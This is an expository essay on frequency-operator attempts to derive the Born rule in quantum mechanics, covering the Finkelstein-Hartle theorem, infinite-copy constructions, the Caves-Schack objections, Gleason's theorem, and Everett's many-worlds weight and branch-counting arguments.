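# Frequency operator arguments for the Born rule and the many-worlds objections to them

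## The Born rule and the frequency operator for finitely many measurements

Under the Born rule, the probability of a measurement outcome is the squared magnitude of that outcome's amplitude in the measured state. Max Born introduced the idea in 1926 in work on colliding particles. According to *The Born Rule* (Neumaier, 2025), Born's version covered only transitions between states, and Wolfgang Pauli extended it to positions and velocities a little later. Textbooks usually list the rule as a postulate, but a number of physicists have tried to derive it. David Finkelstein in 1963 and James Hartle in 1968 began one family of attempts, which Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann took up again in 1989. These attempts start from the way experimenters check the rule, which is to prepare many copies of a system, measure each one and count the outcomes. They treat the fraction with a given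 outcome as a physical quantity belonging to the whole collection, and try to show that quantum mechanics fixes its value without any mention of chance.

The arguments need only a small part of the theory. The state of a quantum system is a vector of length one in a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with an inner product, an operation that takes two vectors to a number and so fixes lengths and angles. For a system with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, the state has the form

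$$|\psi\rangle = a\,|0\rangle + b\,|1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amplitudes. An observable is a measurable quantity, and an operator on the space represents it. Most vectors change direction when the operator acts on them. The ones that only change in length are its eigenstates, the factor by which each one stretches is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues are the possible results of the measurement. Each outcome also has a projector $P$, the operator that keeps the part of a vector lying along that outcome and removes the rest. The Born rule gives outcome 0 the probability $\|P|\psi\rangle\|^2 = |a|^2$. Below, $q$ stands for this squared amplitude, and the running example has $q = 0.9$.

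The rule meant to replace the Born rule is the much weaker definite-outcome rule, which says that if a system is in an eigenstate of an observable, measuring that observable gives the corresponding eigenvalue with certainty. This is the special case of the Born rule in which one squared amplitude equals 1 and the others vanish. In *How probability arises in quantum mechanics*, Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann (1989) describe their project as replacing the postulate that refers to probability with a weaker one about eigenvalues and eigenstates. In *Quantum Mechanics of Individual Systems*, Hartle (1968) calls a quantity "definite" when the state is an eigenstate of it and "indefinite" otherwise, and the theory makes no prediction about an indefinite quantity of a single system. Most measurements are of indefinite quantities, so the predictions for most measurements have to be recovered from a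 rule that doesn't directly cover them. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) notes that without the Born rule, quantum theory would lose much of its empirical content.

Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, observes that the wish for a derivation is especially strong among supporters of deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, above all the many-worlds interpretation, which originated in Hugh Everett's 1957 paper. On that interpretation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains, an experiment with several possible outcomes yields all of them, in different worlds. The quantum state of the universe then has several parts, called branches, each containing a record of a definite sequence of outcomes. Suppose an experimenter measures a system with squared amplitudes 0.9 and 0.1. In a theory with one world, 0.9 is the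 probability that outcome 0 happens and outcome 1 does not. In many worlds both outcomes are certain to happen, so it is unclear what 0.9 could be a probability *of*. The mathematics assigns each branch a number, its squared norm, here 0.9 or 0.1. This number can be called the branch's weight, but calling it a probability requires an argument. Everett gave one based on the properties a measure over branches ought to have. The frequency arguments work differently, and not all of them started from many worlds. *Many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, mesoscopic anthropic principle and biological evolution* (2013) notes that Finkelstein and Hartle worked without reference to the interpretation, while Neill Graham, who independently reached much the same analysis as Hartle, worked within it.

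### Why frequencies alone do not define probability

Long before quantum mechanics, people hoped to explain probability by pointing at frequencies. For a coin to have probability one half of landing heads, on this view, just is for the fraction of heads to settle at one half in a long run of tosses. The natural support for the idea is the law of large numbers. Take $N$ independent trials, each with probability $p$ of success, and let $f$ be the fraction that succeed. Then for any margin $\varepsilon$,

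$$\Pr\big(|f-p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{N\varepsilon^2},$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as $N$ grows.

This theorem cannot define probability, because it assumes a probability for each trial and concludes only that a large deviation is *improbable*. The law allows a fair coin to land heads a thousand times in a row. Independence is also defined in terms of probability. Two propositions are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities, as the encyclopedia article *Probability and Chance* sets out. Explaining "improbable" in terms of frequencies would require imagining a long run of long runs, where a large deviation would again be only improbable. Caves and Schack begin from this point in *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate* (2005), the most detailed critique of the quantum version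 of the program. They hold that inferences always run from probabilities to frequencies.

They also explain why a physicist might expect quantum mechanics to do better. Quantum states, unlike lists of coin tosses, have a geometry. The inner product lets us say how far apart two states are, or whether a state is an eigenstate of some observable, without mentioning chance. Suppose that "the fraction of copies giving outcome 0" is an observable, and that a large collection of identically prepared copies is in an eigenstate of it with eigenvalue $q$. The definite-outcome rule would then give the frequency $q$ with certainty, so there would be no "with high probability" qualification left to explain.

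### The frequency operator

Take $N$ copies of the system, each prepared in the same state $|\psi\rangle$. Their joint state is the repetition state

$$|\Psi_N\rangle = |\psi\rangle \otimes |\psi\rangle \otimes \cdots \otimes |\psi\rangle ,$$

where the symbol $\otimes$ combines the states of separate systems into the state of the whole. Write $P^{(r)}$ for the operator that applies the projector $P$ to copy number $r$ and leaves the other copies alone. The frequency operator is the average of these:

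$$F_N = \frac{1}{N}\left(P^{(1)} + P^{(2)} + \cdots + P^{(N)}\right).$$

The case of two copies shows why this is called a frequency operator. If both copies are in $|0\rangle$, the joint state is an eigenstate of $F_2$ with eigenvalue 1. If one copy is in $|0\rangle$ and the other in $|1\rangle$, the eigenvalue is 1/2, and if both are in $|1\rangle$, it is 0. In general, a joint state with $n$ copies in $|0\rangle$ and the rest in $|1\rangle$ has eigenvalue $n/N$. Many different sequences can have the same frequency (about 17 trillion sequences of 100 copies have 90 zeros), and their states span a frequency subspace. Every vector in that subspace, including superpositions, is an eigenstate with the same eigenvalue. Hartle wrote the operator as a sum over all sequences, each weighted by its fraction of zeros, while the average form comes from David Finkelstein's paper. A few lines of algebra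 show that the two forms are equivalent.

Measuring $F_N$ does not require a special joint apparatus, even though $F_N$ acts on all the copies together. Each projector acts on its own copy, so the projectors commute, and an experimenter can measure $P$ on each copy in turn, scoring 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The average of the scores is the value of $F_N$. Caves and Schack stress this because, in their view, overlooking it has caused confusion in some of the literature. It also matters for the argument, because without this connection to ordinary counting, a theorem about $F_N$ would have no bearing on an experimenter's counts.

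The repetition state of two copies is not an eigenstate of $F_2$. With $q = 0.9$, its components in the subspaces for frequencies 1, 1/2 and 0 have squared norms 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The frequency is indefinite, so the definite-outcome rule gives no prediction. The program depends on how this indefiniteness changes as $N$ increases.

### The Finkelstein-Hartle theorem

The state $|\Psi_N\rangle$ is not an eigenstate of $F_N$, so the vectors $F_N|\Psi_N\rangle$ and $x|\Psi_N\rangle$ differ for every number $x$. The Finkelstein–Hartle theorem states that the distance between them goes to zero as $N \to \infty$ if and only if $x = q$, the squared amplitude.

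Hartle proved it by expanding the square and counting terms, and Das Gupta (2011), in *Born Rule and Finkelstein-Hartle Frequency Operator Revisited*, goes through a version of that calculation line by line. There is a shorter way that also shows where the shrinking comes from. Start with one copy and split $P|\psi\rangle$ into a part along $|\psi\rangle$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$P|\psi\rangle = q\,|\psi\rangle + |\chi\rangle, \qquad \langle\psi|\chi\rangle = 0.$$

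The coefficient is $q$ because $\langle\psi|P|\psi\rangle = q$. The vector $P|\psi\rangle$ has squared length $q$, and its component along $|\psi\rangle$ has squared length $q^2$, so by Pythagoras the remainder $|\chi\rangle$ has squared length $q - q^2 = q(1-q)$.

Now apply $F_N$ to the repetition state. Each of the $N$ projectors contributes $q|\Psi_N\rangle$ plus a leftover vector $|X_r\rangle$, in which copy $r$ is in $|\chi\rangle$ and all the others are in $|\psi\rangle$. Averaging gives

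$$F_N|\Psi_N\rangle = q\,|\Psi_N\rangle + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}|X_r\rangle .$$

The leftovers are at right angles to one another and to $|\Psi_N\rangle$, since any two of these vectors differ on at least one copy where one has $|\chi\rangle$ and the other has $|\psi\rangle$. Their squared lengths therefore simply add. The sum has squared length $Nq(1-q)$, the factor $1/N$ in front divides this by $N^2$, and for any candidate value $x$

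$$\big\|F_N|\Psi_N\rangle - x|\Psi_N\rangle\big\|^2 = (x-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

Setting $x = q$ leaves $q(1-q)/N$, which goes to zero as $N \to \infty$. For any other $x$, the first term also remains, and it does not depend on the number of copies $N$.

The proof doesn't refer to probability, and $q$ enters only as a squared length. Anyone who already accepts the Born rule will recognize $q(1-q)/N$ as the variance of the observed frequency, and the theorem as the quantum version of the law of large numbers. Nobody disputes the theorem, and physicists still use it. Castro-Ruiz, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum incompatibility of Born probabilities*, take it as the standard account of how laboratory statistics stabilize, and use it to show that the frequencies of two incompatible measurements become jointly well defined for many copies. They treat the limit as shorthand for a large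 finite $N$ and don't address what probability means. The dispute is over whether the Born rule can be derived from the theorem without already assuming it.

### Near an eigenstate, and far from every eigenstate

David Finkelstein answered that for large enough $N$ the repetition state is "nearly an eigenstate" of the averaged quantity, and the distance just computed measures the error. For $q = 0.9$ the error is $\sqrt{0.09/N}$, which is 0.03 for a hundred copies and 0.003 for ten thousand. It looks as if the state is approaching an eigenstate with eigenvalue 0.9 and the definite-outcome rule will soon apply for all practical purposes.

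In 1990 Euan Squires pointed out something that seems to contradict this, in a paper on what he called an alleged proof of the quantum probability law. The component of $|\Psi_N\rangle$ in the subspace for frequency $n/N$ has squared norm

$$\binom{N}{n}\,q^{\,n}(1-q)^{N-n},$$

and even the largest of these numbers shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\pi N q(1-q)}$. For $q = 0.9$ it is about 0.13 at a hundred copies and about 0.013 at ten thousand. So the repetition state becomes *orthogonal* to every exact eigenstate of the frequency operator, which is as far from being one as a state can get. (The exceptions are $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, where the state was an eigenstate all along.)

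Both calculations are right, and they measure different things:

| For $q = 0.9$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 10{,}000$ | $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between $F_N\lvert\Psi_N\rangle$ and $q\lvert\Psi_N\rangle$ | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Largest squared overlap with one frequency subspace | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| Distance from $\lvert\Psi_N\rangle$ to the nearest exact eigenstate | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
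| Squared norm in frequencies from 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

This happens because the eigenvalues of $F_N$ crowd together faster than the state narrows. Neighbouring frequencies are $1/N$ apart, but the state spreads over a band around $q$ whose width shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of frequencies inside the band grows as $\sqrt{N}$. For $q = 0.9$ and a hundred copies, the 13 frequencies from 0.84 to 0.96 hold more than 95% of the squared norm. At ten thousand copies, the 121 frequencies from 0.894 to 0.906 do. Each frequency has a smaller share, although all of them lie closer to 0.9. $F_N$ multiplies every component in the band by nearly the same number, so its action closely resembles multiplication by 0.9 even though the state is spread over more and more distinct eigenstates.

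Jerry Finkelstein (a different physicist from David) worked this out in *Do macroscopic properties dictate microscopic probabilities?* (2002) to correct a slip by Yakir Aharonov and Benni Reznik. They had written that a change of size about $1/N$ would turn the repetition state into an exact eigenstate. By Squires's result, the squared size of the required change tends to 2, the value for two unit vectors at right angles. Finkelstein also showed that a weaker claim holds. Suppose we discard every component whose frequency lies more than $\varepsilon$ from $q$ and rescale the rest to length one. By the definite-outcome rule alone, a frequency measurement on this trimmed state is certain to give a value within $\varepsilon$ of $q$, and the trimmed state is arbitrarily close to the repetition state for large enough $N$. Caves and Schack use Squires's observation to dismiss "nearly an eigenstate"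 as unwarranted. That seems slightly too harsh, since the repetition state is close to a state whose frequency is definite to within any chosen tolerance.

For any finite $N$, the state is never an eigenstate of the frequency operator if $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, because every possible frequency keeps some squared norm. With $q = 0.9$ and a hundred copies, the component for frequency one half has a squared norm of about $5 \times 10^{-24}$. The definite-outcome rule applies only to eigenstates, not to states that are close to them. The Born rule would justify neglecting such a small component, because it makes a small squared norm a small probability. Without the Born rule, $5 \times 10^{-24}$ is only the squared length of a vector. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* (2016) objects that David Finkelstein and Graham both rely on the narrowing of the distribution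 over frequencies, which has meaning only through the rule they set out to prove.

Aharonov and Reznik added the premise that the results of experiments are stable against small perturbations of the state. Jerry Finkelstein agreed that, given this premise, the Born rule would seem to follow from the closeness of the trimmed state. But the premise needs to specify which perturbations count as small and how stable the results are, and he noted that it specifies neither. If "small" means small in norm and "stable" means almost certainly the same, the premise already connects norms with likelihoods. Hartle instead took the number of copies to be infinite, so that the error would be exactly zero and the frequency definite in his strict sense.

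## The operator for infinitely many copies and whether it is unique

Hartle's strict sense of "definite" comes from his account of what a quantum state is. Any measurement breaks down into yes-or-no questions, which Hartle calls propositions, such as "the angular momentum is 0". A classical state is a list that marks every proposition true or false. In quantum mechanics some propositions must be marked indefinite, and the state vector is shorthand for the three-valued list. A proposition is true if the vector is an eigenstate of its projector with eigenvalue 1, and false if the eigenvalue is 0. On this view the state summarizes what an observer can predict from knowing how the system was prepared. It is not an objective property of the system, because no measurement on a single system can reveal it.

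The next step is to treat the whole ensemble as one individual system, with its own state vector and its own list of propositions. "The fraction of copies giving outcome 0 is 0.9" is a proposition about this large system, so it could be true even though the outcome for each copy is indefinite. For infinitely many copies the repetition state is

$$|\Psi_\infty\rangle = |\psi\rangle \otimes |\psi\rangle \otimes |\psi\rangle \otimes \cdots$$

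Hartle lets $F_N$ act on the first $N$ copies and leave the rest alone, and then defines

$$F_\infty|\Psi_\infty\rangle = \lim_{N\to\infty} F_N|\Psi_\infty\rangle .$$

The untouched copies contribute only factors of 1 to any length, so the distance between $F_N|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ and $q|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is the same as in the finite theorem. It goes to zero, and therefore

$$F_\infty|\Psi_\infty\rangle = q\,|\Psi_\infty\rangle .$$

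This is an exact eigenvalue equation, so the definite-outcome rule gives the frequency $q$ with certainty. Hartle extends the result to repeated measurements on a single system. If an apparatus records the outcome that follows each occurrence of a particular earlier outcome, it ends up in a state of the same product form, so the frequencies in its record are also definite.

Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann were not satisfied with the limit. Fuchs summarized their complaint in April 1996, in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, a collection of his letters. They held that Hartle proved only that for any tolerance there is a finite $N$ that brings the distance below it. That result is about finite collections, whose repetition states are not eigenstates. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what kind of space $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ belongs to and how $F_\infty$ acts on the other vectors in it.

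### The infinite-copy space

John von Neumann constructed the space in the late 1930s. The inner product of two product states is the product of their inner products on each copy. With finitely many copies, this is zero only if the states are orthogonal on some copy. With infinitely many, it can be zero even if they are not orthogonal on any copy, because the powers of a positive number below 1 tend to zero. For $q = 0.9$, the overlap of $|\psi\rangle$ with $|0\rangle$ has magnitude $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. For a hundred copies, the magnitude is about 0.005, and for infinitely many it is zero. $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is orthogonal to every infinite sequence of $|0\rangle$s and $|1\rangle$s, since no factor can exceed 0.95 in magnitude.

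There are as many of these sequences as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, and they are mutually orthogonal, so the infinite-copy space needs uncountably many basis vectors. $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ and many other vectors in the space still lie outside the span of these sequences.

The space is manageable because it splits into orthogonal pieces called components. Two product states belong to the same component when their tails are essentially the same, meaning that the product of their overlaps from some copy onwards stays above zero. Each component is an ordinary Hilbert space with a countable basis. For the component of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$, one basis consists of the repetition state and all states obtained from it by replacing $|\psi\rangle$ with an orthogonal vector on finitely many copies. Every component contains all states of the first $N$ copies, for any finite $N$. Caves and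 Schack stress that components therefore differ only in their tails.

### What Hartle's extension gets wrong

In his mathematical appendix, Hartle defines $F_N$ on the space spanned by repetition states and, for convenience, sets it to zero outside. Caves and Schack object that this gives wrong answers in cases where the right answer is beyond dispute. The alternating state $|0\rangle|1\rangle|0\rangle|1\rangle\cdots$ is orthogonal to every repetition state, so Hartle's operator gives it frequency 0. But every second copy is certain to give outcome 0, so the frequency must be 1/2. The operator also fails within the component of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ itself. If the first copy is in a state orthogonal to $|\psi\rangle$ and all the others are in $|\psi\rangle$, Hartle's operator gives 0, although changing one copy out of infinitely many can't change a limiting frequency.

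The fault is easy to fix. Since $F_N$ acts only on the first $N$ copies, it is defined on every vector in the space, and one can take the limit as $N \to \infty$ wherever it exists. This gives 1/2 for the alternating state. As Landsman (2008) notes in *Macroscopic observables and the Born rule I. Long run frequencies*, the limit on the component of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is $q$ times the identity operator. The complaint about finite collections therefore seems to me mathematically too strong, because the vectors $F_N|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ converge and their limit satisfies an eigenvalue equation.

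In March 2026, Zhang found another problem arising from the same fault, this time with mixed states, which describe a system prepared at random in one of several pure states, or one entangled with something else. Zhang argues that if repeating any pure state yields an eigenstate of the frequency operator, repeating a mixed state should too. Infinitely many copies of an equal mixture of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ correspond to a mixture of sequences. The only repetition states among them are the two constant sequences, which have zero weight, so Hartle's operator gives zero. Zhang's second calculation starts from an equal mixture of the all-$|0\rangle$ and all-$|1\rangle$ states and gives a nonzero result. To remove the conflict, Zhang proposes also assuming additivity, under which the frequency for a mixture is the weighted sum of the frequencies for its parts.

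The first calculation does expose a defect, which is the zero that Hartle stipulated. If the limit of $F_N$ replaces that zero, the finite theorem carries over to mixed states without any new assumption. A mixed state can always be treated as the state of part of a larger system in a pure state. Applied to $N$ copies of the larger system, the theorem gives the equal mixture a frequency of 1/2, with an error of $\sqrt{0.25/N}$. This confirms Hartle's remark in a footnote that mixtures can be included "in a straightforward way". As Zhang acknowledges, the second calculation describes a different experiment, in which someone picks $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ once and prepares every copy that way, so the frequency is either 1 or 0. Two different experiments can have different results without any incoherence. Zhang leaves the 1989 version of the argument for later work, and the objection does not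 obviously apply to it, because that version doesn't use Hartle's extension.

### Defining the operator directly

Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann look in the component of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ for states in which every copy has a definite outcome. The component contains no such vectors, because it is orthogonal to every definite sequence (except in the trivial cases $q = 0$ and $q = 1$). They therefore use unnormalizable states, as physicists already do for the position of a particle. A particle is never in a state of exactly definite position $x$, but any wave function is an integral over idealized position states, and its squared length is $\int |\psi(x)|^2\,dx$.

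Here each infinite sequence of outcomes has one idealized state, and the integral over sequences needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of sequences. The change from ordinary basis vectors to idealized states must preserve all inner products, and this requirement fixes the measure. For $q = 0.9$, the set of sequences beginning 0, 0, 1 must have measure $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, because that is the squared length of the projection of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ onto those three results.

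The frequency operator then multiplies each idealized state by the limiting frequency of its sequence. *How probability arises in quantum mechanics* makes what its abstract calls "essential use" of the strong law of large numbers at this step. The finite theorem relies on the weak law, which concerns ever longer finite runs. By the strong law, the infinite sequences whose limiting frequency is anything other than $q$ form a set of measure zero. Such a set contributes nothing to any integral, so $F_\infty$ multiplies every vector in the component by exactly $q$.

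In 1995 Gutmann, one of the three, simplified the construction and made it much more general. *Using Classical Probability To Guarantee Properties of Infinite Quantum Sequences* starts from an arbitrary property of infinite sequences, such as "the limiting frequency is 1/2", and defines a function that equals 1 on the sequences that have it and 0 on the rest. The spectral theorem, a standard result about functions of commuting observables, turns this function into a unique projector on the whole infinite-copy space, without a limit of approximate operators. The sequences with the property must form a Borel set, a technical condition that holds for any property one can describe without the axiom of choice.

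Gutmann determines how the projector acts on a product state from that state's measure over sequences, which he obtains from questions about finitely many copies. The state is an eigenstate with eigenvalue 1 if the sequences with the property have measure 1, and with eigenvalue 0 if they have measure 0. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, a theorem of classical probability, these are the only possibilities for tail properties, which do not change when finitely many entries of the sequence do. Every product state therefore either definitely has or definitely lacks any given tail property. Limiting frequency and randomness are both tail properties, and Sidney Coleman and Andrew Lesniewski had already built an operator for randomness. Gutmann acknowledges that the derivation requires classical probability theory, but he points out that the resulting quantum statement does not involve probability.

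An eigenvalue equation of this kind doesn't determine whether an individual sequence, such as 000…, might occur. Fuchs took the projector onto random sequences and altered it in two ways, once by adding the sequence 000… and once by removing a single random sequence. Because $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is orthogonal to every individual sequence, it is still an eigenstate of both altered projectors with eigenvalue 1.

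### Other measures and other frequencies

Caves and Schack accept the mathematics of these constructions but deny that it derives the Born rule. In their view the measure does all the work, and someone who has not yet connected squared amplitudes with probabilities is free to use a different one. They consider a whole family. Take any function $g$ with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$, apply it to the magnitudes of the amplitudes, and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. The standard measure comes from $g(x) = x^2$. With $g(x) = x^4$, squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1 give outcome 0 the value

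$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988 .$$

The strong law also holds for this measure, so almost all sequences have limiting frequency 0.988 under it. The operator built from this measure has $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ as an exact eigenstate with eigenvalue 0.988.

Every $g$ in the family gives the same frequency when each copy is in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$, because the frequency then depends only on $g(0)$ and $g(1)$. For example, the alternating state has frequency 1/2 under every $g$. Caves and Schack conclude that the finite operators determine the infinite one only for sequences in which the outcome for every copy is certain. For other sequences, the operator depends on what one assumes about a single copy.

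Caves and Schack apply the same reasoning to the 1989 paper. They find Cassinello and Sánchez-Gómez's criticism of its derivation of the measure unjustified, and agree that the change to idealized states uniquely determines the standard measure. But they object that the idealized states don't belong to the component, or even to the infinite-copy space, so physics doesn't require the frequency operator to be defined through them.

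### Noncontextual frequencies and Gleason's theorem

One way to exclude the fourth-power rule is to require that frequencies be noncontextual, so that the frequency of an outcome doesn't depend on which other outcomes the measurement could have had. Suppose a system has three possible outcomes with squared amplitudes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The fourth-power rule gives the first outcome

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.375} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

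The second and third outcomes correspond to two perpendicular directions in a plane, and the part of the state in that plane has squared length 0.5. An experimenter can leave the first outcome unchanged and rotate the other two directions within the plane so that one of them lies along this part. The squared amplitudes are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the fourth-power rule gives the first outcome a frequency of 1/2 instead of 2/3, even though the state and that outcome's projector haven't changed. The Born rule gives 1/2 in both cases.

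Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that this holds beyond the example. Suppose a rule noncontextually assigns each outcome a non-negative number, and the numbers for every complete set of outcomes sum to 1. In three or more dimensions, the numbers must then come from the Born rule applied to some state, pure or mixed. That state must be $|\psi\rangle$, because the definite-outcome rule gives the outcome along $|\psi\rangle$ the value 1, and no other state does.

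Caves and Schack argue that this rescue makes the frequency program pointless. Applying the theorem requires a number for each outcome on each copy, and they see no way to interpret that number except as the outcome's probability on that copy. But then Gleason's theorem gives the Born rule directly for a single system, without the need for infinitely many copies.

However, the frequency operator was noncontextual from the beginning, because its definition uses only the projector for the chosen outcome. Zhang lists this noncontextuality as the one additional postulate in Hartle's proof. Noncontextuality also can't be the whole reason that the standard construction yields $q$. In two dimensions, fixing one outcome fixes the other, so there is no context to vary and the fourth-power rule satisfies noncontextuality too. (Zhang uses the same rule in two dimensions as a counterexample to David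 Deutsch's derivation.) Yet the 1989 and 1995 constructions, which are for two-outcome systems, give $q$.

### Does the inner product already fix the measure?

Gutmann derives the measure from the lengths of vectors, although Caves and Schack describe Gutmann as choosing the measure that the Born rule dictates. The projector for "the first copy gives outcome 0" maps $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ to a vector of squared length 0.9, and calculating this length requires no assumption about probability. The fourth-power measure assigns 0.988 to the set of sequences that begin with 0, so it disagrees with the squared length even for the first copy.

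The disagreement matters because the definite-outcome rule can then give contradictory results. Consider the proposition that the running frequency of outcome 0 stays between 0.89 and 0.91 from the $M$th copy onwards. It combines infinitely many conditions, each about finitely many copies. When $M$ is a million, its projector keeps more than 0.998 of the squared norm of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$, and this share tends to 1 as $M$ grows. In standard quantum mechanics, $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ is therefore an eigenstate, with eigenvalue 1, of the projector for "the running frequency *eventually* stays between 0.89 and 0.91". But the fourth-power operator makes it certain that the limiting frequency is 0.988, which is impossible for any sequence of outcomes whose running frequency eventually stays in that range.

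Anyone who adopts the fourth-power operator must therefore give up the usual way of building complex propositions out of simple ones. Landsman cites a theorem that only one assignment of projectors to properties of infinite sequences agrees with the single-copy projectors and respects "and", "or" and "not". This gives the proponents a better case for uniqueness than Caves and Schack allow.

Their case still depends on how quantum mechanics represents "eventually". For every $M$, some of the squared norm of $|\Psi_\infty\rangle$ lies outside the subspace for "from the $M$th copy onwards". The state lies only in the closure of the union of these subspaces, which includes any vector they approximate with an arbitrarily short remainder. David Finkelstein also neglected a short remainder when he called the finite repetition state "nearly an eigenstate". The infinite version has the advantage that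 the standard formalism already neglects such remainders, because it represents propositions by closed subspaces, and it does so without mentioning probability. A critic can reply that physicists have good reason to trust that formalism only because the Born rule makes short vectors improbable.

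## What the result says to an observer who makes finitely many measurements

Suppose the dispute over uniqueness is settled in the proponents' favour, so that infinitely many copies have the frequency $q$ exactly. An experimenter who has measured a hundred copies still has a record of only a hundred results. If many worlds is right, the universal state contains $2^{100}$ versions of that record, one for each possible sequence of results, and in one of them every result is the outcome with the smaller amplitude. The Born rule is supposed to guide an experimenter who has just one of these records, so the eigenvalue equation must have some consequence for her. Everett faced this problem in 1957 without a frequency operator, and his answer is the simplest illustration of the difficulty.

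### Everett's weight argument

Everett treated observers as physical systems, so the record in each branch includes an observer's memory. He wanted to show that a *typical* memory sequence looks as if the Born rule had generated it, which required a measure over branches. *Typical Worlds* (Barrett 2019) reconstructs how Everett chose one. The measure had to be a positive function of the branch's amplitude, and it could depend only on the magnitude, because no experiment fixes the overall phase. It also had to be additive, so that when several branches are counted as one larger branch, the measure of the larger branch equals the sum of the measures of its parts.

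Additivity settles the matter. Write the measure as $g(|a|^2)$. Two orthogonal branches with squared amplitudes $u$ and $v$ combine into one with squared amplitude $u+v$, so

$$g(u+v) = g(u) + g(v),$$

and the only positive functions with this property are multiples of $u$ itself. The measure is therefore the branch weight. The fourth power of the amplitude fails the test, since squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1 would give $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, while the undivided branch has measure 1.

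Everett held that the measure of a branch before a measurement should equal the total measure of its successors. He justified this additivity requirement by comparing it with the conservation of probability in classical statistical mechanics. Barrett finds it unclear how the comparison is meant to work, since classical trajectories don't split. He adds that nothing in the theory forces the measure to depend on amplitudes, and cites David Albert's suggestion that it might depend on how fat the observer is in each branch. Everett at first claimed only that his choice of measure was "not as arbitrary as it appears". Years later, when he edited his thesis for publication, he changed this to say that only one measure satisfies his requirements.

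With the measure in place, the rest follows from the law of large numbers. A branch is deviant if its recorded frequency differs from $q$ by at least a chosen margin. The total weight of deviant branches obeys the same bound as the probability of a large deviation, and so goes to zero as the number of measurements $N$ grows. Everett concluded that the usual statistics appear in almost all branches, measured by weight. He did not call the weight a probability. The original title of his thesis was "Wave Mechanics without Probability", and he took the probability of each branch to be one because he held all branches to be equally actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* accordingly lists a standard of typicality among the things Everett added to the bare theory.

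In *Against Many-Worlds Interpretations*, Kent (1990) objects that this addition has no physical content. Everett's postulates make the state vector a physical quantity, but they don't connect the weights with anything an observer could experience. The result that the deviant weight tends to zero is about the lengths of vectors. Kent argues that even a weight of zero would not make the deviant branches physically irrelevant, because the theory includes no hypothesis about what weight means. Everett also cannot reply that deviant branches are less real than the others, because he insisted that all the branches exist. His reason was that an outside experimenter could in principle make them interfere.

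Bryce DeWitt, who made Everett's theory widely known, anticipated a form of this objection. In *Quantum mechanics and reality* (DeWitt, 1970), he deletes from the superposition every branch whose frequencies differ too much from the squared amplitudes, and reports that the remaining vector differs negligibly from the original as $N$ grows. The same holds if he also deletes branches that fail any finite number of other tests of randomness. He then imagines an alert reader objecting that the argument is circular, since it derives physical probability from a measure on Hilbert space that is itself a kind of probability. DeWitt answers that the "maverick worlds" are all still there, and that statistical mechanics is in the same position. It allows heat to sometimes flow from cold bodies to hot ones, given suitable initial conditions, and physicists don't worry about that possibility. He suggests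 that life may fail to evolve in branches where such anomalies are common, or that a finite universe may have no room for these branches.

The comparison with statistical mechanics answers the complaint that physics should not use a measure over possibilities. Kent replies that his complaint was instead that DeWitt never explains what the measure does in the interpretation. If statistical mechanics had the same gap, that would be a problem for statistical mechanics and would not help many worlds. A gas also has only one actual initial condition, and the fact that heat-reversing conditions are atypical is a reason to think it isn't one of them, whereas in many worlds the deviant branches are actual too. DeWitt's remark about life doesn't remove these branches, because a branch in which one laboratory's last ten results were all extremely unlikely can have the same history as any other branch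 before those measurements, including the emergence of physicists.

### Counting branches instead of weighing them

If each branch is a world with an observer in it, a more obvious way to say what happens to most observers is to count them. Ten measurements of a spin whose squared amplitude for "up" is 0.9 produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ branches. Of these, $\binom{10}{k}$ have $k$ ups, each with weight $0.9^k \times 0.1^{10-k}$.

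| Ups recorded | Branches | Share of all branches | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 73.6% |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 375 | 36.6% | 26.2% |
| 5 or fewer | 638 | 62.3% | 0.16% |

About three quarters of the weight lies in 11 branches, but a clear majority of the observers record five ups or fewer. The gap between weight and number grows with more measurements. After a hundred, the branches with at least 85 ups carry 96% of the weight but make up only about one in four trillion of all branches. Counting branches gives frequencies near one half whether the squared amplitude is 0.9 or 0.5, because the amplitudes don't affect the count as long as neither is zero. The preface to *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Everett, Wheeler and colleagues, 1973), a collection of the early papers, describes worlds "in most of which the familiar statistical quantum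 laws hold". In this example, that is true only if "most" refers to the weight of the branches rather than their number.

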